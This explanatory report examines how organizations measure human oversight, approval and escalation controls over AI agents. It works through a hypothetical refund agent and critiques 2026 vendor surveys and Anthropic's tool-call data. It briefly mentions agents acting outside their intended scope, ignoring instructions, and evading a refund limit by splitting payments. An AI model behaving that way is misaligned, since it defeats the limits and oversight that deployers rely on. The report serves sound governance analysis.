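# Control coverage of AI agents in organizations: human oversight, escalation and how they are measured

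## What control coverage means

Control coverage is the share of an organization's AI agents, or of the actions those agents take, to which a stated control applies. For example, a bank might report that 80 percent of its agents have human oversight, or a retailer might report that a person approved 5 percent of last month's refunds. Security teams and auditors have long used such figures for computers, software and accounting procedures. The practice is newer for AI agents, and people still use "agent", "oversight" and even "control" in different senses.

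In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. The agent may refund up to 200 dollars on its own. A person must approve larger refunds, and a named employee is on call for cases the agent cannot settle.

### Agents, deployers and controls

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. The retailer's system is an agent because it pays refunds, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the surrounding software that handles its memory, tools and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. If the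 retailer uses one language model both to answer product questions and to pay refunds, it should therefore be counted as having two configured systems, because the permissions differ and a control on one may be missing from the other.

The deployer is the organization that puts an agent to work, whether it built or bought the agent. The retailer is the deployer even if it rents the refund agent from a software firm. An agent is in production when it does real work on live systems or for real users. A pilot that runs on copies of orders can lack an approval step without putting anyone's money at risk, so a coverage figure that mixes pilots with production agents is hard to interpret.

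A control is any measure that limits, watches, stops or reverses what an agent does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) defines controls about as broadly, as countermeasures for managing security risks. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for companies, lists controls for agents: permitted and forbidden tools, transaction limits, approval checkpoints, escalation paths, and ways to interrupt the agent and roll back its actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups controls by purpose into prevention, recovery and assurance, which means checking that the other controls work. The retailer's 200-dollar limit is prevention, the power to cancel a refund before the bank settles it is recovery, and a fake claim planted to see whether the approver notices is assurance.

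Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control more narrowly. They separate it from oversight and restrict it to measures that work before or during an operation, which excludes a monthly review of refunds. A company that uses the broader definition and counts such a review will report higher coverage with the same arrangements in place.

### Human oversight and escalation

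Human oversight is an arrangement by which a named person can follow an agent's work and change or stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, sets a similar bar: people must be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which is difficult when agents work faster than any person can follow. The person's involvement can come at different moments:

- **Approval.** The agent waits for a person's consent before it acts. Practitioners call this "human in the loop". A 250-dollar refund stays unpaid until the approver agrees.
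- **Supervision.** The agent acts while a person watches and can step in ("human on the loop"). A shift manager sees refunds as they go out and can suspend the agent.
- **Review afterwards.** A person examines finished work, reverses what is still reversible and corrects the agent's settings. The retailer might check a sample of refunds each Friday.

People also do oversight work before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found that they set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its output. At the retailer, somebody's choice of the 200-dollar figure determines how much the approver sees.

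Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that asks for approval only after doing something irreversible has merely notified the person. For example, if a retailer's approver first sees a 300-dollar refund after the money has left the account, the retailer has no approval step for that refund, even if the screen is labeled as one.

Escalation means passing a case from the agent, or from a monitor, to a person with authority to decide it. It overlaps with approval, but a rule fixed in advance triggers approval, while escalation must also cover cases that nobody listed. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation scheme for company agents, lists typical occasions: the agent lacks authority, its sources conflict, the policy is unclear, or the audit record is incomplete. The agent should then escalate, narrow the action or refuse to proceed. Suppose a customer asks for a 40-dollar refund because a parcel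 never arrived, but the courier's record shows a signature. The amount is far below the limit, so no approval rule applies, but the employee on call should decide the case because the evidence conflicts.

### What the fraction counts

In its simplest form:

control coverage = number of items to which the control applies ÷ number of items in scope

The items counted can be organizations, agents or actions, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the retailer runs ten agents, and only the refund agent has an approval step. In one month the agents take 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are refunds. The 60 refunds over 200 dollars go to the approver.

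| What the figure counts | Calculation | Coverage by approval |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with an approval step somewhere | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Agents with an approval step | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All actions that passed through approval | 60 of 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Refunds above 200 dollars that passed through approval | 60 of 60 | 100% |

Surveys tend to count organizations rather than agents, because a respondent can answer for a company without having a list of its agents. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services, reports that 21 percent of 3,235 business and technology leaders say their organization has a mature governance model for agents. This figure doesn't measure what share of agents anyone oversees, because a company with three agents counts as much as one with three thousand.

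Readers can easily mistake a share of organizations for a share of agents. Gravitee, a software vendor, reported in 2026 that 14.4 percent of organizations say their agents go live with full security approval. An article in the National Law Review concluded that the vast majority of agents launch without complete oversight. The figure does not support that conclusion, because a company that had approved 95 of its 100 agents could truthfully answer that not all of them had full approval. Security approval before launch is also a different control from human oversight of a running agent.

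The share of agents under a control shows how widely a company applies it, but an agent that drafts meeting notes counts the same as one that pays refunds. Measuring the share of actions instead accounts for how much each agent is used. A higher share of actions is not necessarily better, since few retailers want a person to approve a 12-dollar refund, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It is therefore sensible to measure approval coverage as a share of the actions that should require approval.

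However, the deployer decides which actions require approval. Prove AI, a vendor, points out that when a system sends only exceptions to a person, the threshold determines what fraction is covered, and someone can reset the threshold. If the retailer raises its limit to 500 dollars, the approver might see 10 refunds a month instead of 60, and the retailer could still report that every refund requiring approval received it. A coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold. The full calculation, with weights for risk, comes later.

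### Defined, enforced, tested

A coverage figure also depends on how much proof the person counting demands. A control is *defined* when someone has written it down, *enforced* when the system imposes it, and *tested* when a trial has shown that it works. For the refund agent the levels look like this:

| Level | The agent is covered when | It only looks covered when |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | A current document states the 200-dollar limit, names the approver and the person on call, and lists the cases to escalate. | The document names "the support team", or an employee who left in the spring. |
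| Enforced | The payment system rejects a refund above 200 dollars unless it holds the approver's consent, and the person on call has the access needed to suspend the agent. | The limit exists only in the agent's written instructions, or the agent can pay 300 dollars as two refunds of 150. |
| Tested | Testers tried an oversized refund and a split one, and the system blocked both. The approver caught planted false claims. The person on call answered at night and stopped the agent. | Someone checked that the approval button appears on the screen, or the trial took place before the agent gained new tools. |

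The gap between defined and enforced controls is wide for language-model agents because writing an instruction feels like setting a limit. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described an agent that sometimes went off on a tangent instead of following instructions. Zhu and Cai argue that authority should be defined outside natural language, in machine-enforceable permissions that specify named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. A 200-dollar limit on refunds is therefore only defined if it is written in the agent's prompt, but is enforced if it is set in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it.

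Testing has to cover the people who oversee agents as well as the software. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed control design for companies, calls for quarterly drills in which staff override agents and record how long it takes. The drills are meant to prevent "ceremonial oversight", where someone has the power to override an agent on paper but has never used it.

The three levels condense older practice. NIST's *Security Maturity Levels*, part of a review scheme that NIST has since archived, has five: policy, procedures, implementation, test and integration. HITRUST, which runs a security certification program, phrases the first four as questions: does the organization know what it needs to do, does it know how, has it done it, and does it make sure that it works? In the NIST scheme, an organization reaches a level only if it has reached every level below, so a control that runs without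 a policy doesn't reach any level. A written policy matters even for a refund limit that works, because the next software update could remove the limit and there would be no record that it should be there.

"Enforced" is a stricter test than NIST's "implementation", which an organization can meet largely by having staff who know the procedures and follow them consistently. That standard is enough for the approver, who is a person, but not for the agent.

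Financial auditors make a related distinction between a control's design and its operation. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, an auditor evaluates design by examining whether the control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed. The auditor evaluates operation separately, by examining whether the control runs that way and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. *AS 2201* also ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is not sufficient evidence that a control is effective, but most survey findings about AI agents are based only on asking.

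A tested control covers only what it was built for. A fraud ring that submitted 500 false claims of 199 dollars each would collect 99,500 dollars without any approval. The retailer's approval step would still show 100 percent coverage of refunds above the limit and pass its tests. Stopping the ring takes another control, such as a cap on total refunds per day, whose coverage is measured separately.

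### Where the term comes from, and whether a standard defines it

The term comes from information security. Jaquith's *Security Metrics*, a handbook for security managers, included "coverage and control" among the things to measure. One of his metrics was the share of a company's devices running basic defenses such as antivirus software and firewalls. He expected 94 to 98 percent and thought less than 90 might be cause for concern. In 2009 the Center for Internet Security published twenty metrics agreed among practitioners, including coverage measures for vulnerability scanning, patch management, risk assessment and security testing.

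*SMotW #29* (2012), a post in a series that rated security metrics, gave a broader version of Jaquith's measure 56 percent overall and marked it down for accuracy and cost. New computers waiting in a storeroom lower the coverage figure though they pose negligible risk, while a critical server with out-of-date antivirus software can count as fully covered. Similarly, the refund agent with a limit in its prompt can count as covered even though the prompt may not enforce the limit.

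"Coverage" has several related meanings. NIST's glossary uses it for the breadth of an assessment, meaning the number and types of objects an assessor examined. In customer service, Decagon's *AI coverage rate*, a vendor glossary entry, defines it as the percentage of contact types that an agent can handle on its own. This rate measures capability, so a retailer could truthfully claim 90 percent coverage without having any controls. The closest match to the meaning used here is NHIMG's *Control Coverage*, an industry glossary entry about how far an organization's security controls actually reach the accounts, systems and data they are meant to protect. The entry gives no formula for agents and is not a standard.

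As of October 2026, no published standard appears to define control coverage for AI agents, though several bodies are working on human oversight of AI. NIST (2026) was still gathering public input for its AI Agent Standards Initiative in the spring, and its request for information covered human supervision and escalation protocols, according to the law firm Pillsbury. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight of AI systems in general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as covering terminology and requirements, and the British edition of the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from 30 July. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalog of more than 1,500 controls, already has an entry for agents, reproduced on STIGViewer's *AI Agent Governance* page. The entry requires mechanisms to ensure that agents operate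 securely under human oversight, but does not specify what share of agents must have them.

For now, an organization that wants a figure has to write its own definition. NIST's general guide offers a usable form, which includes a numeric statement, a scope, a formula, a data source and a date. For the retailer, the statement might be the percentage of production agents with access to payments for which the payment system blocks refunds above 200 dollars without recorded consent. The date might be 30 September and the data source the system's configuration records. The resulting figure would measure enforced coverage, counted in agents, and a second person could check it.

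## What surveys of organizations report

Most published figures on control coverage come from surveys in which executives or security staff answer for their whole organization. The headline figures from 2026 vary from 6 to 69 percent, largely because the surveys measure different things. Firms that sell controls or advice on them paid for most of the surveys. None of the surveys gives the share of agents that have both a human overseer and a route for escalation.

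### The main surveys of 2026

Three of the sponsors are consultancies: Deloitte, EY and Avanade. EY, which is also an accounting firm, ran several surveys. Its *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) covers US technology companies, and *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers large organizations in 25 countries that already use agents. Avanade, which installs AI systems for other companies, had the research firm Vanson Bourne survey business managers. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports the results.

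Three others, Cequence, Saviynt and Gravitee, sell software for controlling agents. Cequence's product checks what an agent may do at the moment it acts. The company commissioned its survey from the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), and Infosecurity Magazine and Global Security Mag published the findings. Saviynt's software manages accounts and access rights, and Çıtak (2026) reports on the company's survey of security chiefs in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*. Gravitee's (2026) platform manages agents' connections to other software. VentureBeat, a technology news site, polls its own readers and panel members, and Plumb (2026) compares its July and August results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

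| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Question, in substance | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders, 24 countries | Published January 2026 | Do you have a mature governance model for agents? | Organizations | 21% |
| EY | 1,754 senior leaders, 25 countries | July–August 2026 | Can you monitor most or all of your agents, detect their errors and recover from them? | Organizations that use agents | 6% |
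| EY (US) | 500 leaders of technology companies | February 2026 | How many department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight? | AI initiatives, as executives estimate them | 52% |
| Cequence (EMA) | 202 technology and security leaders | 2026 | Do you give agents only the access they need? | Organizations | 32.7% |
| Avanade (Vanson Bourne) | 3,600 business decision-makers | 2026 | Can the AI your team uses act without routine review or approval? | Decision-makers, for each of five kinds of AI | 54–59% |
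| Saviynt | 235 security chiefs and senior security leaders | Published January 2026 | Do you effectively govern AI access to core systems? | Organizations | 16% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, US and UK | December 2025 | What share of your agents do you actively monitor or secure? | Agents, averaged across organizations | 47.1% |
| VentureBeat | 108 in July, 140 in August | July and August 2026 | Do you allow some production changes without human review, or plan to within a year? | Organizations that deploy autonomous agents | 75%, then 56% |

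A high figure can mean more oversight or less, depending on the row. In February, EY estimated that 52 percent of AI initiatives were without formal approval or oversight. Its later survey found that 52 percent of organizations apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents. EY (2026) also released a survey of senior AI executives on 15 September under a headline about oversight falling behind. The three surveys questioned different groups, so they don't show a trend.

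### Gravitee's figure and its several versions

Gravitee's figure is the only one in the table that estimates a share of agents, and it has been reported in contradictory versions. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a developer's blog post, quotes Gravitee's report as saying that organizations monitor or secure 47.1 percent of their agents on average. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives the matching figure of 53 percent not monitored and secured. But Gravitee's press release says that 47 percent are not monitored, and IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) repeats this. The most likely explanation is that the press release gave the monitored share as the unmonitored share by mistake.

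The wording also changed. An agent that is monitored but not secured counts as covered under "monitored or secured" but not under "monitored and secured". IT Brief UK changed the phrase to "without oversight", although a firm can monitor an agent closely without assigning anyone to intervene. The blog's title refers to missing security logs, but logging is a different control.

Accounts also differ on the sample size. According to the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. They were chief information and technology officers, engineering vice presidents and heads of platforms, at banks and companies with at least 250 employees. Some secondary accounts give 919 respondents, the number usually quoted for an unrelated survey by the software firm Dynatrace,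 so the two surveys may have been confused. Alternatively, Gravitee's full report may draw on more people, since the press release calls the 750-person survey part of that report. Gravitee itself gives 750 as the sample size for the monitoring figure and the total number of agents.

The claim that large firms in the two countries run three million agents is an extrapolation. CSO Online gives the inputs:

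(8,250 UK firms + 77,000 US firms) × 36.9 agents per firm ≈ 3.15 million agents

The firm counts are government estimates of businesses with at least 250 employees, and respondents reported an average of 36.9 agents. A few heavy users can dominate such an average. If nine firms ran 10 agents each and a tenth ran 279, the average would be 36.9, though no firm would run close to that number. The calculation also assumes that firms in the sample use agents as heavily as other firms of their size.

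Gravitee then estimated that about 1.5 million agents are ungoverned. Of 3.15 million agents, 47 percent is 1.48 million and 53 percent is 1.67 million, so readers can't tell from the headline figure which percentage is right. Either way, Gravitee applied an average across firms to the total number of agents, which works only if firms with many agents monitor the same proportion as firms with few. Suppose one firm monitors all of its 10 agents and another monitors none of its 990. The firms' average is 50 percent, but only 1 percent of the agents are monitored.

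The respondents may also not have known what share of their firm's agents was monitored. In EMA's survey, 47 percent lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82 percent of enterprises had agents they did not know about. Without a full inventory, an executive can only guess at the share monitored, so the 47.1 percent is best read as an average of executives' estimates.

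### Why the results cannot be averaged

Deloitte's 21 percent and Saviynt's 16 percent are shares of organizations, while Gravitee's 47 percent is an average share of agents, so averaging the three would not produce a meaningful figure.

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) applies much the same figure to two different units. It labels 69 percent as the share of agent *decisions* that a human verifies, but the accompanying text says that humans validate agent decisions at more than two-thirds of *respondents'* organizations. Only 47 percent of respondents listed human review of agents' outputs among their validation measures. The text also describes humans validating decisions using data quality checks, logs and similar tools, so "verified by a human" seems to include much automated checking. The 69 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of actions that a person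 approves.

The surveys also cover different kinds of system. Avanade's respondents answered about five categories of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which software repeats a fixed series of steps. Much of this falls outside this report's definition of an agent. EY's February survey, by contrast, described "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which hardly fits the refund agent in the earlier example. The 52 percent figure from that survey is for AI initiatives in departments, which might include a chatbot for writing marketing copy. Saviynt asked about AI tools with access to business systems such as Salesforce and SAP. These tools are closer to the agents that matter for control coverage.

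"Governed" varies at least as much. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear boundaries on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of their actions. A company with firm approval rules and no live monitoring might reasonably answer that its governance is not mature. EY's July–August survey shows how far the answer moves with the requirement, because the same 1,754 leaders answered all of these:

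| What the organization reports | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| It can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access | 65% |
| Capable human judgment covers most or all agents | 62% |
| Live monitoring covers most or all agents | 52% |
| It applies human judgment consistently to every agent | 23% |
| It can monitor, detect and recover across most or all agents | 6% |

A writer could cite either 65 percent or 6 percent from this list as the share of organizations with control over their agents. The drop from 52 to 6 percent also suggests that monitoring is easier to put in place than detection or recovery. If EY counted live monitoring toward the combined figure, nearly nine in ten organizations with live monitoring lack either detection or recovery on most of their agents.

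Survey results also depend on who answers. Avanade asked business managers about the AI that their own teams use, so its figures reflect what those managers believe is running. Saviynt asked security chiefs, whose job is to notice gaps. Gravitee's respondents include heads of platforms, who may know the agents on their own platform well but not the ones that the sales department bought. Company size also affects the results. In Avanade's survey, 90 percent of respondents at companies with revenue between 500 million and 5 billion dollars wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70 percent at larger companies. A sample with more large companies would have looked more satisfied.

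The sponsors sell products that address the gaps their surveys report. Saviynt sells identity management, and its survey is about AI identities that nobody governs. Cequence sells authorization at the moment an agent acts, and EMA found that only 34 percent of organizations check authorization at that moment. Cequence's technology chief called the result the "exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". The answers can still be accurate, but a sponsor usually influences which questions are asked, how strict the criterion is and which result becomes the headline, and a vendor has little reason to advertise a control that customers already have.

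A vendor's interest doesn't always push reported coverage down, however. Dynatrace, which sells software that monitors computer systems, reported the highest figure here, 69 percent. Dynatrace argues in the report that heavy reliance on manual review limits how far companies can scale, so a large amount of human checking also supports the case for its product.

Press accounts can introduce errors, even when they report an independent analyst's figures. In EMA's survey, 65 percent of organizations reported an agent acting outside its intended scope, including 29 percent with measurable business impact. Global Security Mag adds that "another 36%" caught a near-miss. The 65 percent is probably the sum of the 29 and the 36, because if the 36 percent were additional organizations, the total would be 101 percent and no organization would have had a clean record. If so, more than half of the organizations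 in the 65 percent caught the problem before it did damage.

### Confidence and practice in the same sample

Comparing answers within one survey avoids some of these problems, because the same people answer both questions. In EMA's survey, about 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7 percent applied least privilege to their agents, the security rule that an account gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, a refund agent could read orders and issue refunds but could not open the payroll system.

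The overlap between the two groups is unknown, but at least 61 percent of the sample (94 minus 32.7), or about 124 organizations, expressed confidence without applying least privilege.

That gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, although its exact size is uncertain. "At least somewhat confident" includes both people who are sure and people who are only mildly hopeful. Some respondents may have answered no because they took "least privilege" to mean a formal program, even though they keep access fairly tight in practice. The sample also includes organizations that were only evaluating agents, and these could be confident about access they had barely begun to grant.

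In EMA's survey, 54.5 percent of organizations reported that they required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the requirement. Another 32.2 percent had the requirement but did not enforce it consistently. Coverage of this control is therefore 87 percent if it includes every organization with the requirement, but 55 percent if it excludes those without consistent enforcement. Respondents judged the enforcement themselves, so a technical check might find less.

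OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, found a similar contrast. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of respondents were confident they could carry out the governance activities in the survey. Only 5 percent said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system. These answers are easier to reconcile than EMA's, since a team can be good at writing risk assessments while nobody is responsible for what happens after launch.

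Some similar contrasts draw on more than one sample. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports research by Optro, a seller of governance software, in which 58 percent of business leaders believe that their controls are keeping pace with AI and 18 percent have active measures to reduce risk. Optro combined four surveys from February 2025 to May 2026. The two figures may come from different people in different years, so the gap between them doesn't show that individual organizations are overconfident.

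Confidence varies across surveys. In EMA's, 92 percent of respondents were confident in their governance frameworks, while in Saviynt's, 95 percent of security leaders doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Strata Identity, another vendor of access software, 84 percent doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behavior or access. People seem less confident when asked about a specific test, such as detecting misuse or passing an audit, than when asked about their framework. In either case, stated confidence is a poor substitute for a coverage figure.

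### Whether companies are keeping human review

VentureBeat's surveys covered a narrower question, whether a person reviews changes before they go live. In July, 75 percent of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. That share fell to 56 percent in August, while the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

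Both headline figures combine current practice with plans. Of the August respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32 percent already allowed changes to production systems without human review, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24 percent were building toward it. The combined figure of 56 percent is nearly double the share that already allowed such changes.

Whether the fall could be noise depends partly on the sample sizes. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16 percent had no autonomous agents, leaving about 118. For July, Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives 108 respondents. If the same proportion of them had autonomous agents, about 91 answered for such organizations. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary between random samples of this size, is then:

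√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 91 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points

The fall of 19 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 32 points, or about two standard errors either way. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large between two random samples.

However, a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part each month, so these were not random samples, and the formula can't account for who decided to respond. The share of final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44 to 53 percent, which is unlikely to explain the fall, although Plumb considers it a possible complication. Decision-makers were more willing than the whole group to drop human review in both months (88 against 75 percent in July, and 61 against 56 percent in August), so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Other differences between the July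 and August groups, such as industry or the kind of agent in use, could still matter.

The June survey makes the change harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 enterprises. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* dates the survey to June and puts the share allowing or building toward unreviewed deployment at 66 percent. If that figure also covers only organizations with autonomous agents, the share was 66 percent in June, 75 percent in July and 56 percent in August. July would then be unusually high, and the ten-point fall from June to August could be due to chance. If the 66 percent covers all respondents, the comparable August figure is 47 percent, and the 19-point fall since June is about as large as the one VentureBeat reported.

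The commentary changed just as quickly. On 25 August, Renascence used the July results to argue that companies that had already had an agent fail were rushing to remove human checks. On 8 October, VentureBeat ran a headline saying that companies were losing trust in unreviewed changes. The August respondents were probably more cautious than the July respondents, but a difference between two volunteer samples taken a month apart is weak evidence that companies in general changed their plans. Several more surveys with the same question and the same base would be better evidence than a larger August sample.

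### Whether any survey measures oversight and escalation together

None of these surveys reports the share of agents that have both a named overseer and a defined escalation route. EY's 6 percent figure comes closest, because it includes only organizations with monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities for most or all of their agents. But an organization could have all three without having decided who handles a case that an agent cannot settle. An organization that has them for only most of its agents could also be leaving out the agents that move money.

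One of EY's five criteria for effective human oversight is a tested process for handling exceptions, or cases that fall outside the rules. This is close to tested escalation. The published results do not show how many organizations have such a process, and EY states that its combined measure does not assess whether controls are effective.

The most direct figure on escalation comes from IBM's survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, reported in IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026). In the survey, 32 percent said they expected to need defined human escalation thresholds to manage more autonomous agents by 2027. This figure doesn't measure how many already had such thresholds, since executives who had them might have left the option out and those who had none might have chosen it. A threshold also determines only when a case leaves the agent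 unless there is an agreed person to receive it, and the same survey shows that responsibility is unsettled. Although 98 percent of the executives had formally assigned AI risk at board level, only 17 percent named the chief information or technology officer as responsible for an agent's adverse outcomes, and that was the most common answer.

In OneTrust's survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations encourage the use of agents with defined governance, oversight and controls in place. That option combines three things and describes the organization's general approach, so a company with an oversight policy could choose it truthfully even if half of its agents had no overseer.

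Separate figures for oversight and escalation give only a range for the share of organizations that have both, even when the figures come from one sample. If a share *a* of organizations has one control and a share *b* has another, the share with both is at most the smaller of the two and at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent (or zero, if that is negative). In EY's survey, 62 percent reported capable human judgment over most or all agents, and 65 percent could immediately halt an agent, so the share with both could be anywhere from 27 to 62 percent. Narrowing that range would require a survey question about the combination or access to each organization's responses.

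The Cloud Security Alliance asked 445 respondents what proportion of their organization's agents had a defined owner, in a survey paid for by Zenity, a vendor of agent security software. Only 15 percent of respondents said 76 to 100 percent, and 34 percent said 26 to 50 percent. An owner may be only a name in a budget, so having one isn't oversight as defined here. Future surveys could use the same format to ask what proportion of agents in production have both a person who can stop them and a route for cases the agents cannot settle, and whether the respondent took the answer from an inventory or estimated it.

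## What usage records and technical studies show

Usage records and technical studies tend to give higher figures than the surveys. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that a person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the agent actions it sampled, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Unlike the survey results, these figures don't depend on an executive's impression of a whole organization. But both companies sell AI agents, and each figure covers a narrower set of agents, or a looser kind of control, than a reader might assume.

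### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other firms' software uses Claude. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message, and corresponds roughly to one action. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context, including the deployer's standing instructions and the conversation so far.

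| Share of tool calls | Claude's classification |
|---|---|
| 80% | The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement |
| 73% | A human appeared to be in the loop in some way |
| 0.8% | The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer |

"In the loop in some way" covers much more than approval, and the person in the loop may have no authority over the agent. In a conversation with the retailer's refund agent, for example, the human is the customer, who can't oversee it.

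Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude, which made the classifications, tended to overstate it. In a set that researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that screens users' messages reads human writing, but no human is directing its work. Correcting such errors would lower the 73 percent estimate. If one in ten of the positive classifications were wrong, the true share would be about 66 percent.

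That bound applies only to what Claude could see in each call. Anthropic notes that a deployer may review an agent's work later, outside the API. If the retailer's staff check a sample of refunds every Friday, the tool calls don't include a record of that check. The share of actions that someone eventually reviews could therefore be higher than 73 percent, even though the share with a person involved at the time is probably lower.

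The overall percentages also don't show whether people oversaw the actions that mattered most. About 8,000 of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, and 27 percent of all calls had no apparent human involvement. That 27 percent could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them. A deployer would need the percentage for irreversible actions alone.

Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set the harder tasks. The difference doesn't show that people neglect dangerous actions, because complex tasks such as writing a compiler are often harmless. Some simple tasks carry more risk, such as issuing a refund,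 which moves money.

Counting calls gives busy agents more weight. An agent that makes 900 calls a day counts 90 times as much as one that makes 10, regardless of what either can do. Anthropic acknowledges that this over-represents work with many consecutive steps, especially software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the calls. Developers are often present while a coding agent works, so coding calls may well raise the overall figure for human involvement.

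The sample is also of limited use for measuring control coverage because it includes only agents built on Claude and doesn't separate agents in production from agents under test. Several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations.

### From approval to supervision in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action before taking it, but they can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent.

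Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which this report calls supervision. A measure that counted only approvals would wrongly record the whole change as a loss of oversight.

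Interruptions are only modest evidence of supervision, though. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but nobody knows how closely users watched the other 91 percent of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more input. And many interruptions had little to do with catching a mistake:

- In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.
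- In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.
- In 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The length of a turn also affects how easily a person can oversee it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but few people are likely to watch a screen throughout the longest turns. At the 99.9th percentile, turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

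Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to request missing credentials or access (12 percent) and to seek approval before acting (11 percent).

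These questions resemble escalation, but they go to the agent's user, who may lack the authority to answer them. A developer can choose between two web page designs, for example, but perhaps shouldn't grant access to the payroll database. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The counts leave out cases where the agent should have asked and didn't, which matter most for measuring escalation.

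Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion because such a rule would slow down its product. Its data do support the narrower point that people can actively supervise an agent while approving few of its actions, at least in coding. Developers can run code to see whether it works, and many know enough to judge it. A claims handler supervising an AI agent may have no comparably quick test.

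### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They analyzed the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Because each response covers one system, the results come closer to measuring the share of agents than most survey figures do.

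The researchers report that 68 percent of these systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent run fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this optional question, so 68 percent is about 41 systems. The share among all 86 systems could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the other 26 run at most ten steps, to 78 percent, if all of them do.

We can learn from a limit on steps how soon a person can step in, but not whether that person examines the work. About 93 percent of the systems serve people rather than other software. In some of them, "human intervention" may be only the user's next message.

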